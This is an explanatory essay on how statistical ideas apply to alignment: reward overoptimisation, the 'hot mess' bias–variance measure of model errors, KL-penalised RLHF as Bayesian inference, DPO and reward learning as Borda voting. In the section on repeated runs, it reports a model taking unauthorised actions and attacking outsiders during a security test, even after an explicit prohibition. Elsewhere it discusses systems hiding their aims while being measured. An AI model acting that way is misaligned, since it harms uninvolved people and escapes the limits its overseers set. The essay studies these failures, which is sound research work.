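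Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation, but the reward model is the proxy, so this supports the plainer advice to use a better proxy. More data also helped by improving the proxy. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, the gold reward didn't change, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. This is because those reward models lacked information. If they had been memorising their data, the extra passes should have lowered the gold reward.

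Developers can also improve the proxy by collecting new judgements as the policy changes. If they divide a total distance d into k equal rounds of reinforcement learning, with a fresh reward model each time, and α and β stay constant, then Gao's formula gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The extra gain after k rounds is βd ln k, so going from one round to two adds as much as from ten to twenty. Gao and colleagues published this formula before testing it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues later found that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns. This agrees qualitatively with the formula, but many other formulas would imply diminishing returns too.

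Averaging several models is another standard defence against overfitting. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles help reduce the problem, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that they don't eliminate it. Averaging can cancel mistakes that differ from one reward model to the next, but not those they share. Neither Gao's group nor Aouad's tested deliberate noise as a remedy. Aouad's group flipped about a third of its labels at random, but only to imitate inconsistent raters.

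None of these experiments provides evidence about exams, courts or stock exchanges. Sohl-Dickstein hoped the analogy would offer more than a loose comparison there. He suggested using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on training data, to calculate how much power trade unions should have in order to maximize workers' wealth. He admitted this was blithe. Such bounds usually assume that old and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and he didn't say what the examples would be for a union.

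Random test dates would be easier to study. An education ministry could assign some schools to announced tests and others to surprise ones, and compare their pupils on a different kind of assessment a year later. But teachers and pupils would know about the scheme and adapt to it, which a neural network's parameters can't do. Companies could adapt to the court fee too. If it rises with the square of the number of lawsuits, a company can split its suits evenly among ten subsidiaries and pay a tenth as much.

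## Does splitting errors into bias and variance show how misaligned AI would fail?

An AI system can fail by pursuing the wrong thing very efficiently, as it might when trained on a faulty score, or by erratically doing something different and unhelpful each time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who compared Goodhart's law with overfitting, suspects that very capable AI will mostly fail erratically. He and four colleagues borrowed another tool from statistics, the bias–variance decomposition, to measure how erratic existing models' errors are.

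### Two ways for a scale to be wrong

Suppose somebody who weighs 70 kilograms steps on two bathroom scales three times each. The first scale reads 72 every time, so its average reading is 2 kilograms too high. This error in the average is called bias. The second scale reads 68, 70 and 72. It has no bias because its average reading is correct, but its readings vary, so any one of them may be wrong.

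Bias and variance add up in an exact way. Let f be a reading, y the true value and m the average reading.

1. The error f − y equals (f − m) + (m − y).
2. Its square is (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y).
3. The last term averages zero over all the readings, because f − m does.

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = \underbrace{(m-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

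The steady scale's average squared error is 4, all of it from bias. The unsteady scale's is about 2.7, all of it from variance.

Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to a method of fitting models. They imagine fitting a model to each of many training samples and comparing the models' predictions for one new case. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern is wrong in the same way whichever sample is used, and this consistent error is bias. A very flexible curve also fits the random variation in each sample, so its predictions change from sample to sample, which is variance. Textbooks describe a trade-off because a more flexible method usually has less bias and more variance.

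### From wrong readings to wrong goals

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to AI risk. They reason that a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal should make the same mistakes each time, so its errors will be mostly bias, while the errors of a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal will be mostly variance. Alignment researchers have worried a great deal about consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, such as a superhuman system seizing power to help it reach that goal. Failures from variance would look more like industrial accidents. In the paper's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

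The phrase "hot mess" comes from a 2023 essay in which Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He supported this with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

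The survey is weak evidence because it was small, the raters differed widely about coherence, and the question they answered combined several ideas. It asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A person with ten unrelated hobbies would score badly on the first measure but may not undermine themselves at all.

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters with measurements. They state how their use of the decomposition differs from the textbook's. They run one fixed model on the same task many times instead of retraining it. The variation comes from the random choice of words and, in some tests, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt.

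This difference changes which errors count as bias and which count as variance. Suppose a model picks up a strange habit from an accident of its training data, and a second training run would not have produced it. The textbook definition counts that habit as variance, but here it counts as bias because the fixed model shows it every time it runs. The textbook trade-off between bias and variance doesn't carry over, since it describes how a method responds to new training data.

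The main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance over a set of questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

It runs from 0, when a model repeats every error exactly, to 1, when none of the error is systematic. Because it is a share of the total error, it doesn't depend on how large that error is.

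| Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.999 |

The system in the last row has twice the error-incoherence of the one above it but only about 1/200 of the error, so most people would call it more dependable.

### Longer attempts scatter more

Hägele and colleagues tested three leading models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts, each with different worked examples, and ran each prompt three times.

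For multiple-choice questions, the decomposition uses KL divergence. The error is the average of −ln p across runs, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The bias is the KL divergence from the right answer to the average prediction, and the variance is the average KL divergence from that prediction to the individual runs. The average prediction gives each answer the geometric mean of its probabilities across runs, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to one.

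If a model answering a two-option question gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.1 in the other half, its average error is 1.20 nats. The geometric average of its probabilities is 0.3 for each option, which rescales to 0.5 so that the two sum to 1. The bias is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, the variance is the remaining 0.51, and error-incoherence is 0.42. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.1 every time would have an error of 2.30 nats and an error-incoherence of zero.

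Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with length across all these tasks and models. Open-ended answers about a model's attitudes have no agreed target from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variance of those numbers also mostly rose with length.

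One commenter thought the result trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. It isn't, as a toy calculation shows. Let each step of a task add a random error with variance s² and a consistent error b. After n steps the variance is ns², but the consistent errors have added up to nb, whose square is n²b². Error-incoherence is then

$$\frac{ns^2}{ns^2 + n^2b^2} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + nb^2}$$

which falls as n grows. With s = 1 and b = 0.1, it is 0.99 after one step, 0.5 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. A model that drifted steadily towards a wrong goal would therefore look more and more consistent on longer tasks, and the measurements went the other way. The same calculation weakens one of the explanations that Hägele and colleagues offer, that variance builds up along a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Consistent errors build up faster, so accumulation alone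 can't account for the rise.

Question difficulty might still explain this, because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, they split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

That comparison has another possible explanation that isn't specific to AI. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while long ones can lead to nearly any of them. If so, answers reached through longer reasoning would vary more, whether a person or an AI was doing the reasoning.

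Hägele and colleagues also gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, which let them think for longer. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If the questions alone made long arguments scatter, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. But they suggest that a larger budget may also help a model notice and correct its mistakes, so the questions could still be the cause. A better test would be to give people the same questions and see whether their longer attempts scatter as much.

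### Larger models and a toy optimiser

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory was about intelligence, so the results on model size test it more directly than those on reasoning length. The size results are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions they tended to have higher error-incoherence, because variance shrank more slowly than bias as size increased, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend noisy. In Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In Llama3 models, it didn't rise even in the hardest group. Throughout, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

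RobertM objected in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's abstract picked out the settings where larger models did worse. The post originally made a stronger claim, which RobertM corrected after a reader, David Johnston, pointed out that many of the results had no clear direction. Johnston also noted that the researchers' own announcement had called the relationship "inconsistent". The complaint about emphasis still seems fair. The theory's advance prediction got uneven support, and the paper's strongest finding was about something else.

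In the remaining experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of a real optimiser and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step as a string of digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps alone from each of 4,096 starting points. As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

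RobertM replies that this counts inability as bias. The smallest models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were heading somewhere else. Every run in the training data led to the same lowest point, so there was no wrong goal for a model to learn. "Variance" has also changed meaning again, and now refers to differences between runs from different starting points. The models always chose the most probable digit, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result.

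Johnston thinks the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, but leaves open how strong that evidence is. That seems right for tasks with an unambiguous target. But Johnston also mentions an agent in a platform game that learned to travel to the right instead of going for a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so both goals fitted the training equally well. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent played skilfully but made the same mistake every time, so its error was nearly all bias.

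### Averaging several attempts

If a model's attempts scatter, an engineer can run it several times and combine the answers. Statistics predicts the effect before anybody runs a model. The average of E independent attempts has the same expected value as one attempt, so its bias is unchanged, and its variance is V/E. Writing B for the squared bias, error-incoherence becomes

$$\frac{V/E}{B + V/E} = \frac{V}{V + EB}$$

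If B and V are both 0.10, going from one attempt to ten lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. Total error falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and more attempts cannot bring it below 0.10.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. As expected, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group. A different result would have meant that the attempts weren't independent or that the code had a mistake. So the experiment is a good check on the measurement, but it would have come out the same way if the hot mess theory were false.

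The decomposition is still useful here because engineers can use it to identify which errors repeated attempts can remove. It doesn't help much with an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged over several attempts.

### What "incoherent" came to mean

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherent". The experiments measured whether a model makes the same error twice, but the conclusions relied on the word's everyday meaning, which suggests a muddled agent that can't carry out a plan. RobertM pointed out that a rock is extremely coherent by the paper's definition. Another reader was reminded of McDermott's warning about wishful names.

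The researchers conceded much of this in a reply. They wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that they hadn't studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated the implications, and then revised both the paper and its accompanying blog post.

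| First version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| "scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence" | "scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence" |
| "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
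| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |

These are improvements, and the revised post also has a new paragraph on the method's limits. But Hägele and colleagues still explain incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior", which none of the experiments measured. In the revised abstract, they still infer that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

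Variation can also be part of good performance. In rock-paper-scissors the best strategy is to choose at random, so a perfect player varies their moves. This doesn't affect the results on exam questions, which have one right answer, but it would matter to anyone who used the measure on bluffing or negotiation. It also makes the variance of open-ended answers hard to interpret.

### Where the repeated runs begin

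For a single pass-or-fail outcome, such as one software test in SWE-bench, error-incoherence contains no information beyond the failure rate. If a model fails the test with probability q, the average error is q and the squared bias is q², which leaves a variance of q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, or 1 − q, so the rarer a failure is, the more "incoherent" it looks.

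Over many tests, error-incoherence does add information beyond the average score. If a model always passes half of the tests and always fails the other half, its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, its average score is the same but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it meets a particular condition, which happens in one run out of a hundred. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows the condition, because the score reflects how often the runs differ and doesn't capture why.

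An incident in July 2026 shows how much this can matter. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions of some kind in nine of 43 fresh runs and none in the other 34.

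In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the most serious run many times from just before the act, in a simulation that couldn't affect anybody outside. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. Mythos 5 went ahead in every sample they observed, even with all sixteen. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

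If each run counts as a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is 0.79 for the original runs, 0 for the replays and 0.88 for the replays with the prohibition. The comparison is rough, since the nine original runs didn't all involve the same act. Still, a failure may look like an accident when the repeated runs start from the beginning, and like a settled intention when they start from a later point. The prohibition also raised the model's error-incoherence, even though it made the model far safer.

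Another objection to the measure is that variance mixes up failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read hours earlier, never look for a fact it needed, or have all the information it needs and act badly anyway. An experimenter can use the replays to tell these apart, by restating the relevant information just before the decision or by giving the model an easy way to ask for more. If the failure persists in both cases, missing information isn't the cause.

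The edits by Järviniemi and colleagues come close to the first of these checks. Mythos 5 had the added information when it acted, and it still went ahead with the attack. When the researchers asked it directly in the same circumstances, it mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person. So missing information is a poor explanation of this failure. Distraction doesn't explain it well either, because the model was working persistently at the task it had been given. One incident can't show how common such failures are.

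### What the alignment reading adds

The claim is still definite if we replace "incoherent" with a neutral word: the longer a model works on a problem, the more its errors differ from one attempt to the next. This can be checked on newer models, and it implies that combining repeated attempts, where possible, should help most on long problems. This part of the mapping does well on the first and third of the four questions, because the claim doesn't depend on its original vocabulary and a steady drift towards a wrong goal would have produced the opposite result.

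On the alignment reading, scattered errors also suggest that a system has no stable goal. Johnston gives the best argument for this. A capable system with a fixed wrong goal will usually know which action serves that goal best, and will take it every time unless randomness helps. A system that drew a new goal at random every day would do badly at any plan lasting longer than a day. High variance in a capable system is therefore some evidence against a fixed wrong goal. RobertM answers that a system hiding its aims would behave well while being measured, and its few remaining errors could easily be scattered. Johnston's argument holds for goals that show up in the tests. But a system has little occasion to show a wrong goal when it answers exam questions or repairs software, so these experiments do little to address RobertM's worry.

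The reading also depends on the pattern continuing in much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that making a system act as an optimiser takes great effort, because optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system could change over time. RobertM's post includes a reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems producing grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers have built them. Training is a directed search, so we can't infer how hard a property is to reach from its rarity among possible systems.

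The paper also makes a prediction in the opposite direction, which got less attention. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their own tasks had almost none of the second kind. Where the objective is wrong, they expect the second gap to dominate, because greater capability shrinks the rest of the error. Suppose people want a value of 1 but the training score is highest at 0.7. A model whose outputs average 0.7 has a squared bias of 0.09. If its variance is also 0.09, error-incoherence is 0.5. If a more capable model has the same bias but a variance of 0.01, error-incoherence falls to 0.1.

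So when the score is faulty, better models should fail more consistently. Gao and colleagues' set-up, which has both proxy and gold rewards, would suit a test of this. An experimenter could train policies of several sizes against the same proxy, run each many times on the same questions, and measure error-incoherence against the gold reward.

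## What does a mapping add when the mathematics is identical?

The bias–variance decomposition holds for any set of measurements, so Hägele and colleagues' predictions had to come from what they added to it. For some other mappings, there is a proof that the source and target are the same calculation. Such a proof can't yield new predictions about how an AI system behaves, because two descriptions that share all their equations have the same consequences, and no experiment can favour either.

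An exact match can still be useful when one field has a theorem or tool that the other lacks. Doctors benefited in this way when they learned that Tai's formula was the trapezoidal rule. RLHF has two well-known equivalences. Training under a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference, and learning a reward from many people's choices is equivalent to a method of voting.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

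Developers who use RLHF usually want a policy π that earns a high reward r but stays near a reference policy π₀, the model as it was before this training. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where x is an answer and β is the price of moving away from the reference. A few lines of algebra give the best policy.

1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's answers, so the objective is the average of r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).
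2. Since r(x) equals β ln e^{r(x)/β}, the objective is also −β times the average of ln[π(x) / (π₀(x)e^{r(x)/β})].
3. Let Z be the sum of π₀(x)e^{r(x)/β} over all answers, and let π\*(x) = π₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}/Z, so that the probabilities in π\* sum to one. The objective is then β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π\*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π\*.

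The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Their rewards are 0 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, which normalize to probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. If β is 0.5 instead, the second answer's probability rises to about 0.86.

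Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how strongly the evidence favours that hypothesis, and rescales the results to get a posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior and e^{r/β} is the strength of the evidence. The prior odds are 9 to 1 for the first answer and the reward favours the second by 7.4 to 1, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7.4.

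*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the equivalence was already known in research on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. The equivalence is also the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating posteriors that are too hard to compute.

Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that calling the penalised procedure reinforcement learning is "just a redescription of it". They pointed out that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a language model, whereas a method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works well. This is decent evidence that the penalty preserves the model's fluency and variety. But it supports a plain description, "move the policy towards a target distribution", as much as a Bayesian one.

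Some of the Bayesian vocabulary is also misleading, because the "posterior" is a policy that somebody wants rather than something anyone needs to believe. A statistician can't choose how strong the evidence is, but a developer sets it by choosing β. Developers can also take a trained policy as the new reference and train it again on the same reward. In the example, this moves the shares from 55 and 45% to about 14 and 86%. A statistician would object that this counts the same evidence twice.

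### Why outputs collapse, with and without the penalty

Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if a thousand others are almost as good. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse onto one answer would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model can't prevent it.

The account explained known results, since researchers had already seen language models lose variety and fluency in this way in translation, summarisation and dialogue. It also follows from the first term of the objective, without any Bayesian ideas. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports later results consistent with it: output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

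A more distinctive contribution is to divide the work into two steps. Developers first define the distribution they want, then find a way to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues point out that either step can fail on its own, and later papers identify a way each step can cause collapse.

The target itself can be the problem. Under the formula, the odds between answers a and b are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

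If two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference policy favours one by 1,000 to 1, the best policy favours it by the same ratio. If β is 0.01, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings like these, the target is already concentrated on few answers. Korbak and colleagues were therefore too optimistic about the penalty, which preserves variety only if β is large enough and the reference policy already has the variety people want.

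The approximation can also fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where a valid answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and no trainable model matches the target exactly. Suppose the reference policy is valid half the time, with its valid answers spread evenly over 1,000 possibilities. One available policy keeps all 1,000 and is valid 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the reference. Another always repeats a single valid answer, with a divergence of 7.6 nats. The repetitive policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.0014, even though the ideal policy is varied and always valid.

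Separating the target from the approximation also lets engineers reach the same target without training. In the two-answer example, an engineer could draw answers from the reference policy, keep every draw of the second answer, and keep the first only 13.5% of the time (e⁻²). The kept answers come out 55 to 45, as they would after perfect training, and each one takes about 4.5 draws. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* builds a method on the equivalence for "black-box" agents, whose internal numbers the user can't adjust. The Bayesian reading adds something here because it leads engineers to many existing sampling algorithms.

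Korbak and colleagues admitted that their view offered little help in choosing settings such as β. Nor did it explain why, in experiments by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula can explain this with one more assumption. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, multiplying by e^{r/β} moves the whole curve up by s²/β and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence is then s²/(2β²), so

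$$\text{gain in reward} = s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

This is also the upper limit in Aouad and colleagues' proof. The proof describes the best policies at different values of β, so it fits Bai's measurements only if training passes close to those policies. The result follows from the algebra and the assumption about rewards, and doesn't depend on calling π₀ a prior.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines the risks of using AI systems that predict text, is similarly cautious about the equivalence. The Bayesian result supports thinking of a fine-tuned model as the original predictor updated on the reward. But the result describes the limit that training would reach if it converged, and the paper calls such limits "only suggestive" of what happens in practice.

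### From the formula to direct preference optimisation

The same formula led to a widely used training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference in reward:

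$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Subtracting one reward from another cancels β ln Z and leaves only the two policies' probabilities, which are easy to compute. In the two-answer example, the logarithms of π\*/π₀ are −0.49 and 1.51, which differ by 2, the original gap in reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore skips the reward model. If people preferred answer w to answer l, training lowers

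$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

which makes w more likely, relative to the reference, and l less likely. Developers don't have to generate answers during training, as they do in ordinary RLHF.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. In theory the two methods have the same best policy, so any difference comes from how closely each one approaches it.

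This step needed only the algebra. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum much as above and credit it to earlier work on reward-weighted regression and on matching distributions. Korbak co-wrote some of that work, but the DPO paper doesn't cite his Bayesian paper. It uses control as inference only later, to analyse why PPO can be unstable. A Bayesian could have found DPO easily, because dividing a posterior by its prior gives the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues had everything they needed to do this in 2022, but didn't.

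### Learning a reward as holding an election

A reward model is fitted as though one person had made all the comparisons, so when raters disagree, it has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that it combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by their average vote share in one-on-one contests with the others.

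Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Vote against A | Vote against B | Vote against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest fitted reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted rewards imply that only 42% would. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and β is 1, the best policy gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%.

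In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. At the best fit, a small change to any one answer's reward can't improve the fit. For this model, that means each answer's average predicted vote equals its average actual vote, which is its Borda score. If we count each answer as tied with itself, all answers face the same opponents, so an answer with a higher average predicted vote must have a higher reward.

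*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, in a paper on ranking players in tournaments. At least four later papers derived or restated it before Anderson and colleagues linked it to Borda voting in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the application to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in, or which instructions they received.

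### Experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on invented data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its value to everyone was a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made it worth either 2a or nothing, which still averages a. The option with the highest average value is a = 1, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of a = 0.45, because it loses nearly every comparison when the coin toss makes it worth nothing. The learned rewards followed the Borda scores rather than the averages, as they had to if the proof and the code were correct.

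The second experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the raters' criterion as input, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers also built a *distributional* reward model, which produces a range of possible scores for each answer. They could rank answers cautiously by using a score near the bottom of that range.

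They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
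| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With caution, one version of the distributional model preferred harmful answers roughly half as often as the standard model, but lost two percentage points on helpfulness. In a second version, caution reduced the rate less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The distributional models also detected when the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, the text of the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data, and 53% with both.

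This is good evidence that hidden context matters and that engineers can reduce its effects. It is weak evidence for anything specific to Borda, since almost any rule that mixes the two criteria would give a rate between 3.7 and 52.4%. The percentages also describe only how reward models score answers, since the researchers didn't train a chatbot on those scores.

### Results that came from voting theory

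Once researchers knew the rule was Borda, they could look up its known faults, such as that adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change the winner. In a vote between A and B alone, suppose A wins by 60 to 40. If C is added, everybody ranks C below B, and B's 40 supporters rank C above A, then B wins. So an answer's reward depends partly on which other answers a developer included in the comparisons.

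Duplicates cause a related problem. If three paraphrases of A join the contest, and people are indifferent between them and A, then A's average vote is 54% and B's is 52%, so A wins again. This matters more for RLHF than for most elections because language models produce many paraphrases. As Halpern and colleagues report, Ariel Procaccia and others used the connection with Borda to show that standard reward learning has this fault. They also corrected it by giving less weight to answers with many near neighbours. The correction depends on the chosen measure of similarity between answers.

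Voting theorists also knew that Borda gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best falsely rank B last, A scores 1.2 points per voter, C scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8, so A wins. Raters who cared about the outcome could do the same.

Many developers prepare their data by replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though an engineer might regard it as tidying up noisy data. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so the same votes now produce A instead of B.

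All of these results follow from the Bradley–Terry equations, so a patient person could have derived them without having heard of Borda, but they would first have had to think of the questions. The mapping supplied questions that voting theorists had worked on for two centuries, along with most of the answers. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) has since introduced training losses whose best fits match several other voting rules, so developers can now choose a rule deliberately.

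### How much welfare does a reward model lose?

Votes don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Information about a grant for low-income students is a small nuisance to most users but extremely valuable to a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users value an answer that mentions the grant at 0.4 and one that doesn't at 0.5, while the other 20% value the same answers at 1 and 0. The average value is 0.52 for the answer that mentions the grant and 0.40 for the one that doesn't.

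Which answer wins depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is the value to that person and a larger η means more consistent choices. If η is 1, the 80% choose almost at random while the 20% choose more consistently, and the grant wins 53% of comparisons. If η is 10, the 80% choose the answer they slightly prefer much more often, and the grant wins only 42%. Some inconsistency helps here because it shows which preferences are weak.

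Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied this loss with a concept from voting theory. *Distortion* is the best average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. They proved several limits for large η:

- If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some situation.
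- Borda's worst case, and so that of RLHF without a KL penalty, is at least about η and at most a multiple of η².
- Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head votes against any rival policy, achieves about η/2 and so can't be beaten.
- When policies must also stay near a reference, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

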